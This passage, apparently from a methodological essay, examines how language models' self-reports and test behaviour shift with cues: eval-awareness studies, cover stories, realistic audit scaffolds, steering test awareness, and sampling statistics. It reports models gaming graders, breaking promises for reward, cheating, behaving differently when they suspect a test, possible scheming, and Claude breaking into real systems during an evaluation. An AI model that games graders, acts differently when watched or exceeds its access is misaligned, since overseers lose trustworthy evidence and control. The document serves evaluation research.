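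Cao and colleagues compared the two sets of scores by imagining an investor who buys the fifth of companies with the highest scores and bets against the fifth with the lowest. For months before October 2023, the model's knowledge cutoff, this investor would have done substantially better with the scores from the prompt that stated the purpose. The advantage disappeared after that date, so stating the purpose had not made the model better at reading transcripts. For the earlier months, the training data already contained information about how the companies had fared, and stating the purpose apparently caused that information to influence the scores.

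A hint earlier in the conversation had much the same effect. Cao and colleagues asked the model whether sentiment scores predict stock returns, then gave it the scoring task without connecting the two. They also told the model to rely as little as possible on events after the period in question, which weakened the bias but did not remove it.

An evaluator who chats with a model about her research before questioning it about itself should expect similar trouble, and should not expect to solve it by telling the model to disregard the chat. It is uncertain how far the comparison extends, because GPT-4o-mini had specific facts about stock returns to draw on, while a model that infers the purpose of a self-report question may have only a general idea of how a good assistant answers. The evaluator also lacks the date that let Cao and colleagues tell a distorted score from a better one, so she has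 to measure the behaviour.

The finding applies more directly to the measurement, because evaluators often use a language model to judge how another model behaved. If the judge's prompt mentions that the scores will be compared with the model's self-reports, the judge may produce scores that match those reports. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving the purpose out of the judge's prompt, which takes no extra work.

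### Which test the model thinks it is taking

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a comparison, made at OpenAI, of how six models behaved in a safety evaluation and in comparable situations in real use. In both settings, an agent in the middle of a long task meets something like a warning or a restriction and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluation, which is the reverse of the common worry that a model will behave better than usual when it notices a test.

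The news outlet Infobae reported figures comparing an evaluation of whether agents respect warnings with real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Success was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the evaluation, depending on the model. In 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

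In the evaluation, success depended heavily on what the model took the test to be about. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page that an agent will read, hoping that the agent will obey them. The agent should ignore them and carry on. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for planted text will therefore ignore it too. The model then fails the test because it behaved as a different test would require, much like a cooperative participant who guesses the wrong hypothesis.

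A model's guess about the purpose of a test can therefore matter more than whether it notices the test. Noticing that someone will judge its conduct doesn't tell the model whether to stop at the warning or continue. That depends on what it thinks the judge is looking for, and one guess may lead it to stop while another leads it to continue. An evaluator who records only whether the model noticed the test could find no average effect even if both guesses had large effects, because they could cancel out.

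A model's self-report can change with the purpose it infers for the question. Suppose an evaluator asks a model how often it changes its answer when a user objects. A low number looks like the right answer if the model infers that she is studying sycophancy, but a higher number looks better if it infers that she is studying willingness to admit mistakes.

The gap between 61.3% and 22.8% does not prove that the guesses caused it, because Hsu and Arnesen did not choose which cases received which guess. A clearly worded warning from a credible source is probably easier to recognise as the point of the test and easier to follow. A warning in an odd place looks more like an attack, and a model might ignore it whatever it guessed about the test. Some of the six models may be better at both guessing and behaving safely. The guess could also come after the decision, if a model that is already going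 to ignore the warning writes down a reason.

Hsu and Arnesen dealt with most of these possibilities in a second experiment by telling the models about the test. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one each changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. Since the researchers chose which objective to name, differences between the cases can't explain that result. But telling a model it is in a test of whether agents respect warnings comes close to telling it to respect warnings. The experiment therefore shows that a stated objective changes behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of an objective the model has worked out for itself.

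Six models are also too few for firm conclusions about what distinguishes one model from another, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones. OpenAI notes that models which did better in the evaluation tended to do better in real use. So although the evaluation's rates were too low, they still gave some indication of which models were safer.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split with a different kind of test. It examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning as the model responded to prompts from FORTRESS, a safety dataset. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described it as a test of its boundaries. Here too, the model made the guesses itself, so the prompts that led to each guess may have differed in other ways.

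A brief mention of a test may be enough to change how some newer models behave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that gives a model an obvious opportunity to cheat, and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one change to one environment. The added line also mentions behaviour, which suggests that the benchmark is not only about the score, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare announcement of a test has no significant effect.

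Knowing how often models notice tests is therefore of limited use without knowing which way noticing shifts their behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the published results don't show whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell whether to adjust Anthropic's safety results up or down.

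### Does reinforcement learning strengthen the guessing?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. There is a simple argument that this should also strengthen the model's tendency to guess what graders check. The model has already read a great deal about tests and how people score them, and in some attempts it writes out a guess about what the grader will check. Graders never measure exactly what their designers intended, so a correct guess can earn a higher score than just doing the task. Training then reinforces the guessing along with the rest of the attempt. This can happen without anyone meaning to reward guessing, and without the model having any goal beyond the task.

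The best-known evidence comes from an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) compares a copy saved early in reinforcement learning with one saved late. The share of cases where the model explicitly reasoned that it might be in a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, although the training in between was meant to improve its capabilities, not its awareness of tests. This is one model, however, and the figures count only what it wrote down, so it may have become more likely to spell out guesses it was already making.

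*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs about a grader change what it does. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt could have introduced a demand effect into the experiment, because a capable model might recognise the test and do whatever it thought the evaluator wanted. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 treats the contrast between user and grader as a test and writes the code in the style that the user prefers.

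To instill different beliefs about what a grader rewards, researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

With the late version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, while the other copy broke it 9% of the time. With the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend in coding style, where nothing moral is at stake, though its strength varied between evaluations. None of these versions of o3 had received safety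 training, so the numbers may not hold for models that companies release.

This is better evidence for the argument than the rise in written guesses, because it does not depend on the model writing its guess down. In separate tests, the two o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Some researchers interpret the experimental o3 model's behaviour as scheming, meaning that it pursues its own goals while behaving well enough to avoid correction. They think the model studies the grader because a bad result could lead its developers to retrain it. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Both a scheming model and one that has learned to do whatever a test seems to reward would behave this way. Højmark and colleagues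 acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. A model will follow the grader whether it treats approval as an end in itself or seeks it to protect another goal.

The evidence so far fits the view that models are guessing a question's purpose better than the view that they are scheming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies how reasoning about tests and graders develops. A passage from this work, quoted in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, reports no instances of the model taking on a misaligned persona and describes this kind of reasoning as useful across many tasks.

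An Anthropic experiment provides similar evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers added a prompt saying that they would grade it and made the grader clearly visible. A schemer should do the opposite, behaving well in front of a grader and misbehaving when no one is checking. However, this is a different model from o3, and good behaviour in ungraded conversations can't rule out hidden goals.

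These experiments measured actions, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning also makes self-reports more sensitive to the questioner. It would be surprising, though, if a model that adapts its conduct to a grader never adapted its descriptions of that conduct. If the model adapts them by guessing the question's purpose from cues, an evaluator can reduce the problem by removing the cues. But a scheming model has a reason to conceal its conduct from anyone who asks, so it may give the same false answer to a well-disguised question.

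## Cover stories and disguised questions

A cover story is a stated purpose for a study that hides the real one. Orne thought that participants look for a purpose whether or not the researcher offers one. If he was right, a researcher who says nothing leaves them to guess. Participants who accept a cover story have less reason to keep looking.

Milgram told his volunteers that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. The story was believable, and it explained everything odd about the session: the learner strapped to a chair in the next room, the machine with its row of voltage switches, and the experimenter who wanted the lesson to go on. If Milgram had called the experiment a survey of attitudes to education, the volunteers would have had to find their own explanation for the machine. A cover story must also avoid suggesting an answer. Calling the experiment a study of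 the benefits of strict discipline would have explained the machine just as well, but it would have suggested to the volunteers that a good volunteer carries on.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) told one group of participants only part of the study's purpose and misled another. Tabach recruited the first group, 21 people, for research on how people use AI writing tools. They wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and about half of them first read a notice that software would scan the result for signs of AI. The description of the research was true, but it left out the aim of testing whether the notice changed how people wrote. Another 251 people then compared pairs of these pieces and chose the one "written by a human", which was a misleading request because every writer had the same chatbot.

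At the end, Tabach asked the writers what they thought the study was about, and none of them guessed. This is only mildly encouraging, because the sample was tiny and every writer heard the cover story, so it's possible that nobody would have guessed without it. Tabach also guarded against the story failing by using the submitted text as the main measure, so the writers never had to say whether the notice had affected them.

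### Disguising a question about giving way

Suppose an evaluator asks a model in how many of 100 conversations it would abandon a correct answer because the user objects. She could falsely say that she is checking whether the model can express estimates as whole numbers, and present the question as a sample. This explains why she wants a number but not why she chose this topic, since a question about train delays would work as well. A model that looks for a reason for the topic may well find the real one. She could instead say that she is designing quiz software and needs to know how often an answer on the screen will change after a user objects. This explains both the topic and the number, and it doesn't obviously favour a high or a low answer.

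If the researcher called it a study of open-mindedness, the cover story would explain the topic well but also lead the model to report giving way more often. She might not notice the problem, because models tend to understate how often they give way and she would expect a good cover story to raise the reported number. She could then mistake the effect of a new demand for a more accurate answer.

Cover stories written for people can also make no sense to a model. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model that declined to answer because, as an AI, it could not take part in surveys or accept tokens as payment.

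The evaluator can avoid these problems by stating a true but incomplete purpose, such as comparing how assistants describe their conversations with users. This gives the model no false claim to detect and contains no loaded word such as "sycophancy". But it hides very little, because the question itself mentions a correct answer, an objection and a change of mind, and a model that has read about sycophancy can infer the full purpose from these.

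Filler items are questions asked only to make the critical one less conspicuous. An evaluator who wants to know how often in 100 conversations a model would change a correct answer after an objection could also ask how often it would use a bulleted list, convert miles to kilometres, or ask what the user meant. A person working through a long form may not notice which item matters, but a model has the whole list in its context, and if only one item describes a fault, that item stands out. The evaluator could add other faults, such as ignoring a word limit or inventing a reference, but the list would then start to look like a questionnaire about faults. That could make the model's answers more flattering, since Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers became more flattering as it saw more items of a personality test. The best compromise is probably a list in which several items have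 no obviously flattering answer and a few are mildly embarrassing in unrelated ways.

Filler questions can hide the purpose of a test, but a long list of questions can also change a model's answers by itself. Wang and colleagues asked four models to make 25 budgeting decisions, either one at a time or all in a single prompt. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, made less consistent choices when they received all 25 together, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were unaffected. If a small model's answer changes after an evaluator adds filler questions, the evaluator therefore can't assume that better concealment caused the change.

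An evaluator who wants to know whether a model gives way when students dispute its correct answers can avoid asking directly. For example, she could tell the model that it will answer 100 chemistry questions for students, that some students will dispute correct answers, and that a teacher can recheck some of the disputed ones. She then asks how many rechecks to book. A model that expects to hold firm should book few, and the request doesn't require it to admit a fault. But the number also depends on how cautious the model thinks a plan should be. A model that never gives way might still book 20 rechecks as a safety margin. The evaluator can partly avoid this problem by comparing academic subjects. If the model books 10 rechecks for history and 40 for law, the margin may be similar in both, and the difference may reflect where it expects to give way.

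An even more indirect method is to have the model write the next reply in an unfinished conversation that ends with the objection. This disguises the question very well, but it measures the behaviour itself instead of producing a self-report, so the evaluator still doesn't know what the model would have said about that behaviour.

None of the studies discussed in these sections compares a model's self-reports with and without a cover story, so it is unknown whether any of these versions makes the reports more accurate. The nearest evidence comes from studies that reveal more of the purpose. For instance, Blandfort and Pawar found that naming reward hacking pushed estimates of it to zero. This suggests that it is worth leaving the name out, but it doesn't show that stating a false purpose would work better than stating none.

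### Hiding the test and hiding its purpose

An evaluator might want to hide that she is running a test, or only to hide what she is testing. She can rarely hide the test when she asks a model to report on its own conduct. Ordinary users don't ask an assistant to estimate how many times out of 100 it would abandon a correct answer, and a question that names the conduct so precisely looks like research whatever the cover story. Questions about what the model has just done are an exception. A real user who has won an argument with a chatbot might well ask, "Did you only change your answer because I objected?"

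For most self-reports, a cover story can hide only which answer would look good. That may be more useful than hiding the fact that the model is being tested, since Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model what a test was about changed its behaviour, while telling it only that it was being tested made no significant difference.

Hiding the test matters more when the evaluator is measuring a model's behaviour than when she is asking the model to describe it. If a model says it holds firm but does so only when it knows it is being tested, its report will seem accurate in any test it recognises. Realistic test scenarios therefore matter even when the evaluator only wants to know whether a self-report is true.

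### Making test scenarios realistic

OpenAI tests new models by having them continue real conversations, so the user's messages are genuine. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined how well this hides the test when GPT-5.2 continues ChatGPT conversations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read real conversations, simulated ones and traditional evaluations, and judged whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation.

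The copies classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. They also classified 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations. For simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one, so at most about 14%. This is a large improvement, but the comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started. A new model would have to continue from an older model's replies, and it might detect that they don't sound like its own.

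Coding agents are harder to place in a realistic simulation because a single session can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the results. They then showed a detector, based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past command results and read-only versions of network services.

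A test that is hard to recognise can still give wrong answers. Williams and colleagues were generally close in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, but they underestimated by a factor of 21 how often it would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

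Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat missed the true rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The evaluator could search WildChat for conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer, then have her model write the next reply, so that she measures how it responds to objections people really made.

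When no real conversation contains the situation, researchers must invent one. Many use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, makes up a scenario and plays both the user and the software for the model under test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to make these audits more convincing. In one, the auditor drafts several versions of each action, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the auditor continues with the version the copy judges most like real use. In the other, used only for programming tasks, the tested model runs inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, with its usual instructions and tools.

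One study measured realism by showing the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time.

| Model under test | General audits: standard | With revised actions | Coding audits: standard | Inside a real coding product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
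| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and combining them helped more, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the audit more than nine times in ten. These figures probably overstate how often the models notice an audit unprompted, but they show that there are differences to find.

Revising the actions also pulled audits away from the topics they were meant to test. This drift was worst with GPT-5.5 as the critic, because it took the audit's goal into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. However, the audits that stayed on topic still showed gains in realism.

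The models also behaved differently in the more realistic audits. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, while both Claude models were more likely to give in when a sympathetic user pushed back once. In the running example, a crude test could therefore make a model look firmer than it is.

Anthropic has begun to build scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic infrastructure around them. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, models may still recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and Anthropic's ways of measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic therefore also relies on evidence that doesn't require a convincing test, such as monitoring models in actual use. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that Anthropic's measurements of Claude Opus 4.8 conflicted,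 as the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, but data from Petri suggested the opposite.

Some tests may be impossible to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details. Tests of sycophancy are easier to disguise, because users object to correct answers every day.

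### Steering instead of storytelling

A developer with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the model's recognition of a test without telling it anything false. This is a form of steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken some property.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, began with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in a pair differed only in a detail such as a web address, which was plausible in one and obviously made up in the other. Another model marked the passages where the tested model's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a classifier to recognise the internal activity behind those passages, then edited the parts of the model most closely aligned with it. (They changed the model's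 weights, while most steering changes its activity as it runs.)

On held-out requests, the edit reduced the share of responses showing the suspicion from 17.7% to 0.81% for QwQ-32B and from 22.9% to 6.16% for Qwen3-32B. When the models were asked for forgeries, such as a fake academic transcript from a real university, QwQ's compliance rate fell from 36.2% to 28.8% after the edit, while Qwen3's more than doubled, from 20.1% to 41.8%.

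Qwen3's result could mean that the model was willing to forge documents but held back when it suspected a test. But when Abdelnabi and Salem steered it to be more suspicious, its compliance also rose slightly, to 22.2%. That is hard to explain if steering changed only how strongly the model suspected a test. The steering direction may include a more general wariness about what the user wants, which a model needs in order to refuse harmful requests. In some of the marked passages, the model reasons that the user may be testing it and that it should therefore stay firm.

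Anthropic faced the same ambiguity with Claude Opus 4.6. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that suppressing internal representations of being tested modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse, with limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic concluded that the model might be more willing to assist misuse in real use than its tests suggested. But it said that considering whether a request is a test may simply be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would do the same with real users. thezvi also reports that the steering made the model say less about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, in which cooperation with misuse increased but deception and power-seeking changed little.

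It is also hard to tell whether steering has worked when a model seldom mentions tests anyway. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a judge model to check the outputs of six open-weight models for signs of awareness, and it found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. When they steered four of the models towards awareness, the models mentioned tests more. Steering away from awareness did not consistently reduce these mentions, because there were so few to remove. Strong steering could also break a model, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty responses.

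None of these experiments steered a model while asking about its own conduct. Steering could help if the model shades its answer because it thinks someone is assessing it. But even a model that doesn't suspect a test can read in the question that a user objected and the assistant abandoned a correct answer, and can still treat that as a fault to deny. An evaluator who tried steering would also want to steer with equal strength in a random direction, to check that any change in the self-report did not come from general damage to the model.

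### Is it acceptable to deceive a model?

Experimental economists try to reduce demand effects without lying. Wang and colleagues list "avoid deception" alongside minimising demand effects among the principles of experimental design in economics. The usual reason is that all researchers depend on participants' trust. Economists pay participants according to their choices, and the payments influence behaviour only if participants believe they will receive them. A researcher who lies about a payment may get a good result from that study, but makes participants doubt the next researcher's instructions. Most economists do allow researchers to withhold the hypothesis, so a researcher may describe a study's purpose incompletely but not falsely.

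Psychologists have been more willing to deceive, because they think some behaviour can't be studied otherwise and a debriefing can repair the damage. It isn't obvious how much they gain by it. Tabach cites an experiment with more than 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. If disclosure changes so little, lying to hide the hypothesis can't achieve much either, at least in experiments of that kind.

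The economists' argument can apply to models through their training data. A model normally keeps no memory of one conversation in the next, so a false story told in one can't make it suspicious in another. But researchers publish their prompts, and developers train later models on text from the web. In 2024, for example, Anthropic and Redwood Research put online tens of thousands of transcripts from experiments in which they had led Claude 3 Opus to believe that Anthropic was retraining it for new objectives. A model that learns from such transcripts can recognise that story. It may also learn that what researchers tell models about their situation is often untrue, which is more damaging.

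An evaluator can protect a particular cover story by keeping its wording private, although this prevents others from repeating her study. She can't prevent a general loss of trust this way, because readers of a paper that admits to using a secret cover story still learn that she deceived the model. Evaluators' choices could still affect what later models expect, even though models have already read about Milgram and decades of psychology experiments that relied on deception. Those experiments give some force to the argument that one more cover story will hardly matter, but they deceived people, and accounts of researchers deceiving models are much newer and still few.

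Losing models' trust would cause problems well beyond questionnaires. An evaluator may need a model to believe her when she truthfully says that its answer won't affect its training, or that a warning is real and it should stop. Anthropic has described an accident that shows how much can depend on what a model is told. In some cybersecurity evaluations, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with a partner. Claude found real systems, took them for part of the exercise and broke into them. Nobody had intended to deceive it, and an invented purpose for a questionnaire can't cause that kind of harm when the model's only output is a number. But the accident is a good reason to avoid making false statements to agents that can act on them.

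The moral objection is that deceiving a model might wrong it. This depends on whether models have interests, which nobody knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that when Mythos 5.1 had to choose among measures for its own welfare, it most often prioritized those that provided information, such as telling it about harmful mistakes. Its most frequent concern was that its self-reports might be invalid, because it might answer positively only because of training. That concern applies equally to its stated preference for information, so the preference is weak evidence that deception harms it. In defense of cover stories, a false purpose for a short questionnaire is a mild deception by the standards of human research, and an accurate self-report could help developers treat models better if they do have interests.

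The practical case against lying is stronger than the moral one, at least for self-reports. Evaluators can avoid loaded words without losing trust by giving a true but incomplete purpose for their questions, and no one has yet shown that a false purpose works better. An evaluator who wants to use a false purpose should first test it against the true one, and keep it only if it brings the model's answers closer to its measured behaviour.

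## Asking each question in a separate conversation

An evaluator can also hide her hypothesis without a cover story by asking about each side of a comparison in a separate conversation. Suppose she wants to know whether a model predicts that it will give way to experts more often than to beginners. If she asks about both in one conversation, the two questions differ only in the user's expertise, so the model can easily infer what she is studying. It may then give the same estimate twice to avoid looking biased. If she asks in separate conversations, neither one contains the contrast.

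Asking both questions in one conversation is a within-subjects design, and asking them in separate conversations is a between-subjects design. In studies of people, a between-subjects design hides the comparison from participants, but the people in the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the question, and it takes many participants for those differences to average out. A within-subjects design avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves, but it reveals the comparison to them.

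With a model, the evaluator gets both advantages. Every fresh conversation starts from the same trained model, usually costs less than a cent, and has no record of the others as long as any memory feature is off. The main risk is accidentally asking the questions in the same conversation. *MacBehaviour* (2024), for example, describes a software package for running psychology experiments on models. The trials in a run share a conversation, so each trial has the earlier ones as context. An evaluator who puts both conditions in one run therefore has a within-subjects design, perhaps without noticing.

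Hiding the comparison from the model is not always worth it. When Blandfort and Pawar put two situations in one prompt and asked the model where it would be more likely to show a behaviour, the answers correlated with measured behaviour at +0.22, compared with +0.04 for separate rates. A model that has to choose between history and law can name either without admitting a rate. Separate conversations matter more when any difference between the answers would look like a fault, as it would if the model were asked about its behaviour with experts and with beginners.

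### Branches

A branch is a copy of a conversation, continued separately from a chosen point. Suppose a model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model changes its answer. In one branch the evaluator asks, "Did you change your answer because the user objected?" In another she asks, "What led to your final answer?" The text before the question is identical in both branches. Researchers can't do this with people, because two people never have the same past and one person can't go back to the moment before the first question. The evaluator still needs several continuations of each branch, because a model's answers vary randomly even when the text is the same.

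Branches can also show how much an earlier conversation affects an answer. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) sends a model the same final message after the full conversation, after a short reconstruction of it, and on its own. To measure the effect of a chat about sycophancy, an evaluator could ask the model how often it gives way to users, both at the end of that chat and in a new conversation, and compare the answers.

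That study passes the earlier conversation to the model as quoted text instead of replaying it turn by turn, which can affect the answers. Rost, Figlia and Wallraff (2025), in *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)*, showed four small open-weight models short user-assistant exchanges and asked whether they would like to interact with such a user again. Half the time, the prompt included an introduction saying that the model was taking part in a scientific study. When the user's tone was ambiguous and the exchange appeared as one block of text, the models answered yes 87.5% of the time without the introduction and 27.8% with it. When the same exchanges appeared as real chat turns, the figures were 64.1% and 59.0%. The analysis was exploratory and used only ten ambiguous exchanges, but in the text-block format the introduction lowered the share of yes answers for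 all ten. An evaluator who branches a conversation should therefore replay it in its original format.

Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents a model's answers from building on each other. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and counted recurring themes in their answers, such as shame and fear of replacement. Some sessions kept the whole conversation history, and others started a new conversation for each question. The first answers contained an average of 2.33 themes in both conditions. The count then rose by 0.044 per question with the history and fell by 0.037 per question without it. Averaged over whole sessions, the difference between the two conditions was small and could have been zero.

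Conversation history can also change how stable a model's answers are. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave models personality questionnaires in 250 different orders. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the answers of models with more than about 50 billion parameters vary less from one order to the next, but made those of smaller models vary much more. The large models' more stable answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since a model can be consistent by matching its earlier answers.

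Asking each question in a separate conversation can't hide the purpose of the questioning if a question names the fault. It also can't correct a habit of denial that the model learned in training, because the model has the same training in every conversation.

### What counts as a sample

Asking a model the same question in a thousand separate conversations is closer to asking one participant a thousand times than to asking a thousand participants. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which models playing patients completed a questionnaire in 50 separate runs and gave the same score in all 50 for about 30% of the combinations of item and condition. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes more generally that repeating a prompt only samples again from the same distribution. It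 adds that different models aren't independent of each other either, so a study of twelve models has fewer than twelve independent subjects.

Repetition does make the estimate for one wording more precise. But the evaluator wants to know what the model reports about itself, and her wording is one of many that she could have used. Suppose the average answer varies between wordings with a standard deviation of a, and individual answers to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of s. If she uses P wordings and collects S answers to each, the variance of the overall mean is

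a²/P + s²/(PS).

More answers shrink only the second term, so she needs more wordings to shrink the first. For example, a yes-or-no question might have s = 0.50, the spread when a model says yes half the time, and a = 0.10, meaning a change of wording typically moves the rate of yes by ten percentage points. The table shows the resulting standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, for 1,000 answers divided in different ways.

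| Wordings | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.02 |

The usual formula ignores wordings, so it gives a standard error of 0.016 in every row. With one wording, the evaluator would report a margin of error of about three percentage points when the real one is about 20. Her 1,000 answers give an estimate only about as precise as 25 answers would, each to a different wording. With 20 wordings, they are equivalent to about 350 such answers.

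Using one answer per wording would give the smallest standard error, but the evaluator could not tell the effect of wording from random variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who take a single output from each prompt may overestimate how much the prompt matters. A few dozen answers to each of 20 wordings is a reasonable compromise.

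The value of *a* differs between tasks and can be much larger than in this example. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that use images of a robot at work to score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when exactly the same request was repeated ten times, and 0.52 when the instruction was paraphrased. If self-reports behaved like that, almost all the uncertainty would come from the choice of words.

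Answers to questions about values, which are closer to self-report, also depend heavily on wording. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. They measured how much each model's answer varied over ten repetitions and over 30 versions of the system prompt, then compared the sum of the two with the variation between models. The sum was larger for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two kinds of variation exaggerates the noise, but running such a survey once clearly can't place many of these models relative to one another.

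To get an accurate standard error, an evaluator can average the answers to each wording and calculate the error from those averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly groups each evaluation prompt with its paraphrases and all their outputs, which reduces 670 outputs to 52 independent units in one test. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same item can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. Strong effects are still clear after this correction. The 470 usable answers that Rost and colleagues collected carried only about as much information as 55 independent ones, but the models' preference for friendly users over abusive ones remained overwhelming.

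An evaluator comparing two conditions should use the same wordings in both. If one wording produces high answers about experts and beginners alike, its effect cancels in the difference. Wording then adds error only to the extent that the difference itself varies between wordings. If that variation has standard deviation d, the variance of the estimated difference is d²/P + 2s²/(PS), and d is often smaller than a.

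The wordings also have to mean the same thing. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) looks for ambiguous survey questions by having simulated respondents reason aloud before they answer. In its example, the question is how often people have encountered AI-made content, and they might answer partly according to how well they think they can recognise it. An evaluator could use the same method to find and discard paraphrases that differ in meaning from the original question.

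Averaging over wordings reduces noise but doesn't remove a cue they all share. If all 20 wordings describe giving way as a failure, the average will be precise but still too low.

### What a model assumes when it sees one condition

People in a between-subjects experiment have lives and surroundings that don't depend on which condition they receive. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) points out that this isn't true of the people a model simulates, because the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves unstated and can do so differently in each condition.

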